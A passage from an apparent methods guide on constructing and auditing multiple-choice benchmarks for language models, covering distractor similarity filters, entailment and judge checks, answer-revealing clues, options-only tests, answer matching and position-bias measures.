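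When too few candidates survive, GPT-4o-mini writes more. The inference model then retests all the options, and a language model rewrites any distractor in an entailment relation, for up to three rounds. It is instructed to change a colour, an object, a quantity or a state instead of adding or removing details of position. This is sensible because adding a detail to a sentence usually produces one that entails the original.

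Even so, one of Wang and colleagues' example questions has this fault. It asks what path the wearer took after buying ice cream, and the key is "Go straight to the left." Two of the distractors repeat the key and add a walk to the park or to the café. Both entail the key, so a test-taker can rule them out without watching the video, which raises the guessing rate from one in five to one in three. The inference model may have put the probability of entailment below 0.7. A later step could also have introduced the fault. That step revises questions that a model can answer without the video, and its prompt requires at least one longer option whose information overlaps with the others. An evaluator who edits options after the entailment check has to run the check again.

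### Why the limits do not carry over

Wang and colleagues chose their similarity limits, 0.25 and 0.92, in preliminary experiments with one embedding model and one kind of answer. Another model may give unrelated texts a similarity of 0.6, in which case the lower limit would remove nothing and the upper limit might remove half the usable distractors. Ha and Yaneva's two sets of embeddings differed in this way. Rescaling one set to match the other would not be enough, because embedding models also rank pairs of texts differently.

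The best similarity limit depends on the wording of the texts as much as on the model. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that embeds two texts and uses a fixed similarity limit to decide whether they still mean the same. Within a single embedding model, the best limit differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs that shared many words and pairs that shared few. In one deployed system, faithful rewordings of an instruction scored between 0.87 and 0.99, and versions with a changed meaning scored between 0.83 and 1.00. A limit of 0.92, near the middle of both ranges, would reject some faithful rewordings and accept some versions with a changed meaning.

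### Hard cases for cosine similarity

Negation is the best-known difficulty. In one of Frias's examples, an instruction to withhold a study drug from anyone who reports chest tightness, changing "withhold" to "administer" left the similarity at 0.96. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences about research grants raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bears and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation, and most of the general-purpose embedding models failed to place the paraphrase clearly closer to the headline.

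The cause seems to be shared wording. People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, but a paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's naturally written pairs, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full paraphrases shared about 6%. The reversal was closer to the original in all 180 comparisons.

Frias then built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words. On these pairs, the two best embedding models gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So embeddings carry some information about negation, but differences in wording usually affect similarity more. The experiment is small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, all written by one language model. Further training may also help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tuned MPNet,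 the model family that includes the UCS-Bench embedding model, on synthetic examples of negation and hedging.

Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,000 questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differ only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. It measured how often the right answer was closer to the question. Thirteen models averaged 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and MPNet scored 51.5% on the main version.

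Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found a similar dependence on the written form in 24 models. Two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The models also did badly at recognising equal quantities written differently, such as a number in digits and in words, or "one hour" and "60 minutes".

Cosine similarity cannot show which of two statements is more general, because it is the same in both directions and entailment is not. No similarity threshold can therefore separate the second and third rows of the earlier table. Weakened rules cause a related problem. When Frias changed "must" to "should", every weakened rule in the first test set stayed closer to the original than any of the five faithful rewordings did.

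Missing a paraphrase of the key harms a multiple-choice test more than rejecting a wrong answer as a duplicate. A paraphrase with a low similarity to the key passes the filter and becomes a second right answer. The opposite of the key, or the key with a different number, is a wrong answer, so rejecting it only loses a usable distractor.

If the program retrieves candidates by their similarity to the key and filters them with the same embeddings, it is unlikely to retrieve a paraphrase that the filter would miss, because that paraphrase's embedding would be far from the key's. UCS-Bench has less of this protection because it retrieves by question and answer together but filters by answer alone, and random selection has none.

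Entailment models also make errors. Frias replaced the similarity check in the deployed system with an entailment model. The model distinguished changed meanings from faithful rewordings 83% of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53% of the time, close to guessing, on a second set from a separate authoring session. The second set had only 40 pairs, so the 53% figure is rough.

Two options may also be equivalent only in the context of the question. One question in MMLU-Pro, the revised knowledge test with machine-written distractors, is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero" and one distractor is "does not change". As bare phrases, neither entails the other. An entailment model is more likely to detect the equivalence if the evaluator first turns each option into a full statement, such as "the atomic number changes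 by zero". Balepur and colleagues estimate that 22% of MMLU-Pro questions have a distractor that is actually correct, up from 10% in the original MMLU.

### Checks that use the question

Overlapping options need a check that takes the stem into account, and the most convenient one is a language model judge. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to build exercises in which a model must choose the right software function for a user's request. The program retrieves the 20 functions most similar to the request, and Amazon's Nova Pro removes any that could plausibly fulfil it. Instead of using a fixed lower limit on similarity, the program sorts the functions by similarity and discards those that come after a sharp drop. This cutoff adapts to each question, but the judge is the only protection against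 a second right answer.

The wording of the judge's instructions may matter. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean evaluation, instructs its question-writing model to look for a reading of each wrong option that would make it correct too, and to rewrite the option if it finds one. For the option "praises the user's work more than it deserves", a judge with this instruction would look for undeserved praise in the transcript, which is a more definite task than deciding whether the question is sound.

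Judges make mistakes even with good instructions. Balepur and colleagues compared the judgments of 23 language models with human labels for 19 kinds of flaw. On questions from AI benchmarks, the best model reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They also asked three strong models to fix the flaws in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had a new flaw. A judge may also lack the knowledge that a question requires. If it fails to recognize Benemid as a brand of probenecid, it will accept both as options.

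Raina and colleagues propose a smaller, specialised detector as part of a framework for rating whether distractors are incorrect, plausible and diverse. The detector takes a passage, a question and one option, and outputs the probability that the option is correct. An option counts as incorrect if that probability is below a threshold. They tested the detector on existing exams, where the right answers are known.

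| | RACE++ (school and college tests) | Cambridge English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Share of right answers that the detector recognised (recall) | 73% | 66% |
| Share of options it called right that were keys (precision) | 80% | 62% |

The detector classified 27% of the known right answers as incorrect in one set and 34% in the other, and it would presumably miss second right answers about as often. The best threshold was 0.25 for one set of English reading tests and 0.04 for another, so this kind of threshold doesn't transfer either. The underlying model reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and many transcripts are longer. It is also likely to be least reliable on hard questions, which matter most for strong models, since its accuracy fell from 90% at the easiest Cambridge level to 57% and 64% at the two hardest.

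The diversity rating can hide duplicate distractors because it averages over all pairs. A model scores how equivalent each pair is, from 0 to 1, and the rating is 1 minus the average score. If two of three distractors are identical and the third is unrelated, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, which gives a diversity of 0.67. Three mildly related distractors, with a score of 0.33 for each pair, get the same rating, although only the duplicates let a test-taker eliminate two options by logic. Evaluators can find duplicates by using the highest score instead of the average.

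Expert reviewers can catch what all these programs miss, if they have the time and the right task. Three experts independently answered 985 of the UCS-Bench questions, and Wang and colleagues rephrased or dropped those on which the experts clearly disagreed. The experts averaged 91% on the rest. Disagreement is a useful sign that a question has two right answers, but this check misses such questions when all three experts prefer the same answer. Asking reviewers to mark every option they would accept avoids this problem.

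In some fields an evaluator can test directly whether each option is correct. Yu and colleagues built questions about repairing software in which each option is an edit to a program. They applied every edit to the same version of the program and ran its tests. The key is an edit that passes, and every distractor must fail, however similar it looks to the key. No comparable test exists for one-line descriptions of behaviour.

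Models' answers can reveal faulty questions that earlier checks missed. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used answers from 114 models to look for questions that better models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, according to labels from a panel of strong models. Questions with duplicate options or no single best answer tended to rank lower, probably because good models consistently reject a wrong key but split between two right answers. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), automatic warning signs found between two and four of the nine flawed questions that experts had identified among 373. Such methods can be used to choose which questions a person should read first, but they miss many faults.

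### Setting a limit from a labelled sample

*A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery, 2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate distractors. An evaluator therefore has little choice but to label some examples from the pool being used.

It is better to sample candidates for labelling from each key's nearest neighbours, since the search will choose distractors from there. A random sample of pairs would contain too few duplicates to be much use. If every description in a pool of 200 has one paraphrase there, only 100 of the 19,900 pairs are duplicates, and a random sample of 200 pairs would contain about one. The labeller reads the transcript and decides whether the candidate would also be a right answer.

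Suppose the evaluator labels 200 such candidates and finds that 40 would also be correct answers and 160 are usable as distractors. These invented results show the effect of four upper limits on similarity.

| Reject at or above | Second right answers caught (of 40) | Usable distractors lost (of 160) | Questions left with a second right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 30 | 20 | 19% |
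| 0.85 | 36 | 56 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 39 | 104 | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. At 0.85, 4 right answers and 104 usable distractors remain, so 4/108 = 3.7% of the remaining candidates are right. Three distractors drawn at random from them are all wrong with probability (1 − 0.037)³ = 0.89, so 11% of questions have at least one distractor that is also right. The true figure is probably higher if the program takes the nearest candidates instead of random ones.

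Lowering the limit to 0.80 roughly halves the faults, but it leaves only 56 of the 160 usable distractors. Combining a looser limit with a judge works better. A limit of 0.90 leaves 10 right answers and 140 usable distractors. If a judge then rejects 8 of those right answers and 14 of the usable distractors, about 5% of questions still have a fault, as with the 0.80 limit, but 126 usable distractors remain.

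A sample of this size gives only rough estimates. Catching 36 of 40 is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 96%. The evaluator should also confirm the chosen limit on new examples, preferably by other writers. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words in common, then tested it unchanged on two other sets of texts. Its accuracy, averaged over changed and unchanged meanings, was 75% on the first set but only 53% on the second, which was written in a separate session.

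A similarity limit that is too strict removes the distractors that require the finest distinctions, starting with "praises the user's work more than it deserves", and leaves ones that are easier to reject. The problem is hard to notice because accuracy rises, as it also does when the evaluator removes second right answers. A behaviour with many similar behaviours in the pool may lose all its good distractors, while one with few loses none.

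An upper limit on similarity can reject good distractors, as UCS-Bench illustrates. When its pipeline runs out of candidates, it asks a language model for a distractor that changes one concrete attribute of the key, such as left to right. A retrieved answer that differed from the key in just that way might well have a similarity above the 0.92 limit and be rejected. Reading the rejected candidates just above the limit is a quick way to find such losses. If most of them are plainly wrong answers to their questions, the limit is too low.

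## What the options give away

A question can have plausible distractors and exactly one right answer, and a test-taker may still find the key without reading the stem. *Multiple-Choice Answers* reprints options from an Ohio high school graduation test and leaves out the questions. One set is 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. Three of these contain a 7, so 2 kg is probably wrong. A reader might then guess that the question involves converting 7 grams to kilograms, which gives 0.007 kg. That is the key. (The question is about the fat in a loaf of bread.)

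Noticing the repeated 7 takes no knowledge of weights, but working out the likely question and converting the units takes most of the knowledge the question was meant to test. Much of the disagreement over multiple-choice tests of language models is about how often models do each.

### The most central option

NBME, which writes medical licensing exams in the United States, warns question writers about a flaw it calls convergence, in which the correct answer is the option that has the most in common with the others. Its example asks where local anesthetics work best. Each of the five options combines a form of the drug (anionic, cationic or uncharged) with a side of the nerve membrane. A test-taker can rule out "anionic", which appears only once, and "outside", which appears less often than "inside". That leaves two options. Because most of the five mention a charged form, the test-taker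 picks the charged one, "cationic form, acting from inside the nerve membrane", which is correct. According to NBME's guide, this happens when question writers write the correct answer first and make distractors by varying it.

White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, stated three rules for deducing the correct answer from the options alone, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the rules.

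A search for the texts most similar to the key works much like those exam authors. In the invented pool, it might produce this set:

- agrees with whatever opinion the user states (key)
- disagrees with whatever opinion the user states
- agrees with whatever opinion its developer states
- agrees to whatever request the user makes

Three options mention agreeing, three mention an opinion and three mention the user. Only the correct answer mentions all three, so a test-taker can find it by counting how many of them each option mentions.

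Embeddings show the same pattern. The following derivation has no published source, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on real benchmarks. Let k be the key's embedding, scaled to length 1, and let every distractor have cosine similarity c with it. Each distractor is then

d = c k + √(1 − c²) u

where u has length 1, is at right angles to k, and gives the direction in which the distractor differs from the key. If r is the cosine between two distractors' directions, the similarity between those distractors is

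c² + (1 − c²) r

When the distractors differ from the key in unrelated directions, r is 0 and the similarity between any two distractors is c². At c = 0.8, this is 0.64. With four options, the key's average similarity to the other three is 0.80, and a distractor's is (0.80 + 0.64 + 0.64)/3 = 0.69. In this case, picking the option with the highest average similarity always finds the key.

| How the distractors differ from the key (c = 0.8) | r | Similarity between distractors | Distractor's average | Key's average |
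|---|---|---|---|---|
| in directions as far apart as possible | −0.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| in unrelated directions | 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| in partly shared directions | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| in nearly the same direction | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The first row shows a risk of the distractor diversity that Raina and colleagues recommend and the UCS-Bench pipeline rewards. Pushing distractors apart while keeping them all close to the key spreads them around the key, which makes it easier to find. In the last row, the distractors cluster together and the key is the odd one out, which also helps identify it.

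If each of the n − 1 distractors has cosine similarity c to the key and they differ from it in unrelated directions, the key's average similarity to the other options exceeds a distractor's by c(1 − c)(n − 2)/(n − 1). This gap is zero for two options and grows as options are added. It is largest at c = 0.5, so moderately similar distractors reveal the key more clearly than very similar ones do.

The formula assumes that unrelated texts have a similarity near 0, which is often false for raw embeddings. In one model tested in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026), distinct options had an average similarity of 0.80. Subtracting the corpus's average embedding reduced this to 0.46, which means that much of the similarity came from a component all the embeddings shared. If that component gives every pair of options a similarity of 0.80, no option is central, whatever the formula predicts. An evaluator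 should therefore subtract the pool's average embedding before looking for this clue. Subtracting the average of each question's own options is a mistake, because in the same experiment it left even paraphrases of one option with a similarity of only 0.19.

### Removing the central-option clue

One remedy is to choose some distractors as neighbours of another distractor. In a quarter of the questions, picked at random, the program takes all three distractors from the key's neighbours. In the rest, it takes one neighbour of the key, such as "praises the user's work more than it deserves", and then two neighbours of that distractor. The key is then the central option in only a quarter of the questions, so picking the most central option scores 25%, the same as guessing. However, the two distractors from the second search are easier to rule out, because at c = 0.8 their similarity to the key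 is only about 0.64.

Searching from the stem also works in principle. If the key and distractors are all equally similar to the transcript and differ from it in unrelated directions, every pair of options is equally similar. But this search has the faults described earlier, such as ranking "answers in French" highly because a story is set in Paris.

Whichever method the evaluator uses, a short program can check the result by always picking the option with the highest average similarity to the others. If similarity gives no clue to the answer, the program should score 25% on 200 four-option questions, with a standard error of about 3 points. A score above 31% suggests that the key is too often the option most similar to the others, and a score below 19% suggests that it tends to be the odd one out. The check is most sensitive when it uses the same embeddings as the distractor search. Repeating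 it with a second embedding model helps show whether the clue is in the texts themselves or only in the first model's embeddings.

Counting questions have a one-dimensional version of the problem. If the right answer is 6 and the distractors are 4, 5, 7 and 8, the key is in the middle. Wang and colleagues avoid this in UCS-Bench by making the right number the second largest or second smallest of the five. But a test-taker who learns that rule can discard three options and guess correctly half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The rule does not always hold, since in one published example the options are zero, one, two, three and five pieces of dough, and the key is two. Drawing the key's rank at random for each question would make rank useless for guessing.

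### Length, wording and repeated use

A long key is a familiar clue, because an author who wants the key to be beyond dispute adds conditions and details to it but writes the distractors quickly. NBME gives the example of a question about secondary gain whose key is much longer than distractors such as "synonymous with malingering". Test-takers also learn to reject options containing "never", because absolute statements are seldom true. Another clue is a word, or part of one, that the stem shares with only one option, as when a patient describes the world as "unreal" and the answer is "derealization".

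NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the US, suggests moving some of the key's details into the stem and using a repeated word in more than one option. In the invented pool, the stem is a fixed transcript, so the evaluator can't add details to it but can shorten the key or choose distractors with a similar amount of detail. *TutorCaseBench* has a model rewrite all the options in a common style, which is safe only if their meaning stays the same.

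In *EGOSTREAM* (2026), a test of memory for video, the key was the uniquely longest option in 12.41% of questions, and the model chose the uniquely longest option in 12.07%. These similar rates give no sign that the model favours long options. Telling whether length reveals the key also requires knowing how many questions have a uniquely longest option. If half of them do and there are four options, it would be the key in 12.5% of all questions by chance.

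Drawing distractors from other questions' keys creates another clue, which is visible only across questions. Each of the 200 descriptions is the key once, and the test needs 600 distractors, so the average description is a distractor three times. But similarity search picks some descriptions more often than others. A description used as a distractor in nine questions is right in only one of its ten appearances, while one that the search never picks, perhaps "ends every message with a haiku", is right whenever it appears. A model given one question at a time cannot count appearances, but a model trained on part of the test can learn the pattern. Using every description as a distractor exactly three times removes the clue, because each is then right in a quarter of its appearances.

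### Options-only tests

An evaluator cannot list every clue in advance, but can check for all of them together with an options-only test. The evaluator gives a model the options without the stem and compares its accuracy with chance.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on held-out questions. The last column below corrects for guessing, so that 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect score, which puts benchmarks with different numbers of options on one scale.

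| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy without the question | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 93% | 0.91 |

Two of these benchmarks are attempts to remove clues from earlier ones. The original TruthfulQA had an "odd one out" clue, so a later version gives each question a single distractor. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, chosen partly because models prompted with only the options do worse on it. The trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so removing the clues that one method finds can leave many that another can use.

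Training makes the test more sensitive. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro from 23% to 41%. But a high score after training means only that keys and distractors differ in some learnable way, not that an ordinary model uses the difference. Prompting the tested models is therefore more relevant for an evaluator who wants to know whether today's scores are inflated. Training matters more if developers might train on similar questions. A trained classifier would have little to learn from the 200 questions in the invented pool, so prompting several strong models is the practical choice there.

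### The blind test in UCS-Bench

Wang and colleagues used a related test to find questions that needed rewriting. They gave GPT-5 each question and its options without the video, and if it chose correctly, they judged the distractors ineffective and replaced them. Because GPT-5 saw the question, this test also catches answers that follow from common sense, such as a cup being on a table. In the invented pool, the question never changes, so withholding the transcript amounts to an options-only test.

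Some distractors were obviously unreasonable, and some correct answers contained more information than the other options. The replacement distractors were meant to contain at least as much information as the correct answer.

The rule for choosing which questions to rewrite is flawed because it doesn't exclude lucky guesses. With five options per question, GPT-5 would guess about 200 answers correctly in a set of 1,000 questions with no clues, and all 200 questions would count as faulty. If it then guessed at the rewritten versions, it would get about 40 right, so its accuracy on the whole set would fall from 20% to 4%. Further rounds would push it towards zero. Annotators are instructed to repeat the test until the model fails or guesses at random, but they can't tell from a single correct answer whether the model guessed.

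If GPT-5 scores below chance without the video, anyone who knows its guess can rule that option out. When there are only two options, this reveals the correct answer. The filtering also puts GPT-5, and models that make similar guesses, at a disadvantage in the real test. If such a model learned the answer from the video half the time and otherwise went with its guess, it would score about 52% on the filtered questions, compared with 60% on unfiltered ones.

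Asking GPT-5 several times does not solve this, because a model can give the same answer every time and still be right only by luck. It is better to look at accuracy over the whole set. If it is well above 20%, the evaluator can read the model's explanations, find what the keys have in common, and correct that in every affected question, including those the model got wrong. Accuracy on a new run should then be near 20%. *EGOSTREAM* used a blind test in this way and reported that a Qwen model without the video scored close to chance in every category except social questions, where it reached 35%.

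### When success without the question is legitimate

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) question whether a high options-only score is always a flaw. They tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from the benchmarks ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without writing out its reasoning first.

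All the models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. Making GPT-5 Mini reason longer barely improved its options-only score.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger classified 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC to see how the models chose answers without the question. Some traces relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the model recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves, or guessed the missing question and answered it. Superficial cues were more common in the wrong answers. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong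 one.

These last figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A question invented to fit the wrong option can hardly match the real one, which has a different answer, so some of the contrast was inevitable. The 83% is still striking, but models may have seen some of these questions in training. The traces may also omit the real reasons for a choice, although they passed three standard checks, including one in which the researchers planted clues and found them in the traces.

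*BenchMarker* applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if at least two of three strong models answer it without the stem and the question they infer differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%. Balepur and colleagues then removed the questions with shortcuts from 12 benchmarks, and the ranking of ten models did not change. This is reassuring if only the ranking matters, but the models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, and most were far enough apart that small changes would not reorder them. The 6% may be too low, because the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA online, and a model that remembers a question can reconstruct it without reasoning.

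This defence works best for questions about general knowledge. In the invented pool, a model cannot infer the transcript from four descriptions of behaviour. If it beats chance without the transcript, it must be using some difference between the correct answers and the distractors, and the evaluator should look for that difference.

A model's explanation can help find the flaw in a set of options. One ARC question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, explaining that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer picked the correct option.

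### Reasoning with the options in view

A model that has the question may still use the options to improve its answer. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown measured this with 27 models and 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025). Their test conditions included showing the model only the options, only the question, both together, and the question first with the options added after the model had reasoned.

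Their measure of exploitation is

E = (M − 1/n) − F (n − 1)/n

where M is the accuracy with options, F the accuracy in free text and n the number of options. Rearranged, this is M − [F + (1 − F)/n]. The part in brackets is the free-text accuracy plus lucky guesses, so E is whatever the options add beyond that. A model with 60% in free text and 90% on four options has an expected score of 70% and an E of 20 points.

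Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when shown the options. The gap was smaller for OpenAI's o3, which scored 77% without them. Working out an approximate answer and choosing the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

Some of the gap may come from grading. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with fixed rules for numbers and formulas, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, whereas a letter is hard to misread. Checking a result against a list is also a real skill, though few users need it. "Exploitation" is therefore a harsh name for all of E.

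One of the two common defences tested put "no other option is correct" in place of the key in a quarter of four-option questions and in place of a distractor in the rest. When models saw only the options, this cut the lead of reasoning models over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the drop came from reasoning models choosing the new option too often. They chose it 56% of the time, but it was right only 25% of the time.

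The other defence was to use more and harder distractors. When models saw only the options, most did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU after rescaling for the number of options, but reasoning models still did better on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU. MMLU-Pro was also easier than MMLU for the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained. Harder distractors evidently do not remove clues, and distractors written by a language model may add some.

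The 2026 ICML version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model chooses often misrepresents its actual mistake. This weakens the case for graded distractors like those in *STEPBENCH*, where the distractor a model picks is supposed to show what it misunderstood.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Later models reason better, so their options-only scores could well be higher. An evaluator should measure those scores instead of relying on these figures.

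### Open answers matched to a reference

Chandak and colleagues conclude that in most cases evaluators should stop showing options. In answer matching, the tested model answers the question in its own words, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer, which doesn't require solving the problem.

They compared this with other methods on difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers can be checked by a program. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

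| Method | Agreement with the true grade of the free answer |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, with no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Judging each option separately gave an average accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often marked different questions correct. A realistic average therefore doesn't guarantee that a method marks the right answers correct. For ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions the model got right with options and wrong without them.

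On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, people graded the free-form answers. Recent matching models agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and several models changed rank. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

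The comparison uses the correctness of free answers as the ground truth, so the low figure for multiple choice, 0.26, reflects the gap between recognising an answer and producing one. It does not show that multiple choice measures recognition badly. Producing answers matters more for most uses of language models, which is the strongest reason to prefer free answers.

Answer matching also needs suitable questions. Many exam questions make sense only with their options. Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, which eliminated more than half of the two sets and left mostly science and mathematics questions. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, since a model that does well only under answer matching would be suspicious.

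In their 2025 position paper on multiple choice, Balepur and colleagues also favour open answers for many purposes, but they would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension and for tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as grading another model's work. As a compromise, they propose that the model choose an option and explain why it is right. Lucky guesses can then be identified by their bad explanations, though someone has to grade the explanations.

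The invented pool shows why options remain useful. A model asked to describe the transcript in its own words might write that the assistant "is too eager to please". This is true, but it fits both the correct answer and the distractor "praises the user's work more than it deserves". A question that offers both descriptions forces the model to choose between them.

An evaluator can get both kinds of evidence by asking for a description first and showing the four options afterwards. Raman and colleagues found this order most useful for models that can answer at once with a single letter, since a reasoning model may start over when it sees the options. The options cannot change the description, which the model has already written. A second model can then compare the description with all 200 entries in the pool and name the best match, or report that several fit equally well. The tested model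 never sees those entries, so their wording cannot help it, and a random match would be right only 0.5% of the time.

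## Position bias, label bias and how to tell them apart

Even when the wording of the options doesn't reveal the correct answer, a model's choice may depend on how the evaluator lists them. Four effects can cause this.

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, while label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its symbol, such as the letter A. A third effect comes from worked examples, the solved questions that evaluators often put in the prompt before the real one. If the answer to every worked example is B, a model may copy the pattern and answer B.

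The fourth effect comes from the form of the reply. A model that must answer with a single letter can match its preferred option to the wrong letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares a model's most probable letter with the answer it writes out in words. In models trained to follow instructions, the written answers were more robust.

In an ordinary test, the first option is always A and the second is always B. A model that picks the first option too often also picks A too often, so counting its answers can't show whether the position or the letter caused the bias. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to assign letters independently of position.

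| Change to the test | If the model has only position bias | If the model has only label bias |
|---|---|---|
| Print the letters in another order, such as C, A, D, B | it still favours the first place | it favours whichever option carries the A |
| Remove the letters | the preference stays | the preference disappears |
| Make all options identical and assign the letters at random | it picks the first place too often | it picks A too often, wherever A stands |

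Removing the letters also changes the reply format, because the model can no longer answer with a letter. A change in its answers may then come from the missing labels or from the new format.

### Measuring the effect of order

Suppose a model answers each of the 200 questions in the invented pool four times, with the key at A, B, C and D in turn. It gets 120 questions right every time. On 20 it picks the same wrong description every time, and on the other 60 its choice changes with the order.

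| Letter | Right answers with the key at this letter | Accuracy | Times the model chose this letter (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 168 | 84% | 236 |
| B | 150 | 75% | 200 |
| C | 144 | 72% | 188 |
| D | 138 | 69% | 176 |

The position gap is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, here 84 − 69 = 15 points. It is easy to understand, but it uses only two of the four accuracies, and noise alone can produce a gap. If the 60 unstable questions were coin flips at every letter, the gap would be about 4 points.

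The standard deviation of recall uses all the positions. Recall for a letter is the accuracy on questions whose key stands at that letter. With r₁ to r_k for the k recalls and r̄ for their mean, the formula in *SATA-BENCH* (2025) is

RStd = √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / k )

In the example, the standard deviation of the recalls is √((9² + 0² + 3² + 6²)/4) = 5.6 points. The evaluator should print the recalls beside this number, because it does not show which letters the model favours. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the mean accuracy, so the same spread gives a larger value for a less accurate model.

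A chi-square test asks whether the chosen letters are more uneven than chance would make them. If O is the number of times the model chose a letter and E the number expected from even choices, then

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With four letters, a chi-squared value above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. In a single run of 200 questions with 50 keys at each letter, the model in the example might choose the letters 59, 50, 47 and 44 times. The value is then (81 + 0 + 9 + 36)/50 = 2.5, far from significant, although the position gap is 15 points. The test is weak here because most of the answers are right and the right answers are evenly spread. Pooling all 800 answers gives 10.1, which would be significant, but the test assumes independent answers and each question contributes four. *Maya a1* avoids that assumption by shuffling the results among the positions within each question 2,000 times and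 comparing the real spread with the spread in each shuffle.

Unlike the position gap, which depends on moving the key, the chi-square test can also detect changes in models' answers when only the distractors move. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the key at D on every question, swapped only the distractors at A and B, and still found significant changes in models' answers.

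In the example, the flip rate is 60/200 = 30%. It counts changes in the chosen option, not the letter, so a model that always answers A flips on every question. The flip rate doesn't show which direction the answers move, and it includes flips on ambiguous questions and flips from random variation between runs. It depends on how many orders the evaluator tries. In *Maya a1*, two random orders exposed 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve.

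Averages over the orders hide the same instability. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, point out that a model can average 50% accuracy by getting the same half of the questions right in every order or by getting every question right in half of the orders. They propose reporting "worst accuracy", the share of questions a model gets right in every order tried. In the example it is 120/200 = 60%, against an average of 75%. In their tests of ten small models on 17 tasks, worst accuracy on a few orders predicted the flip rate over all possible orders well.

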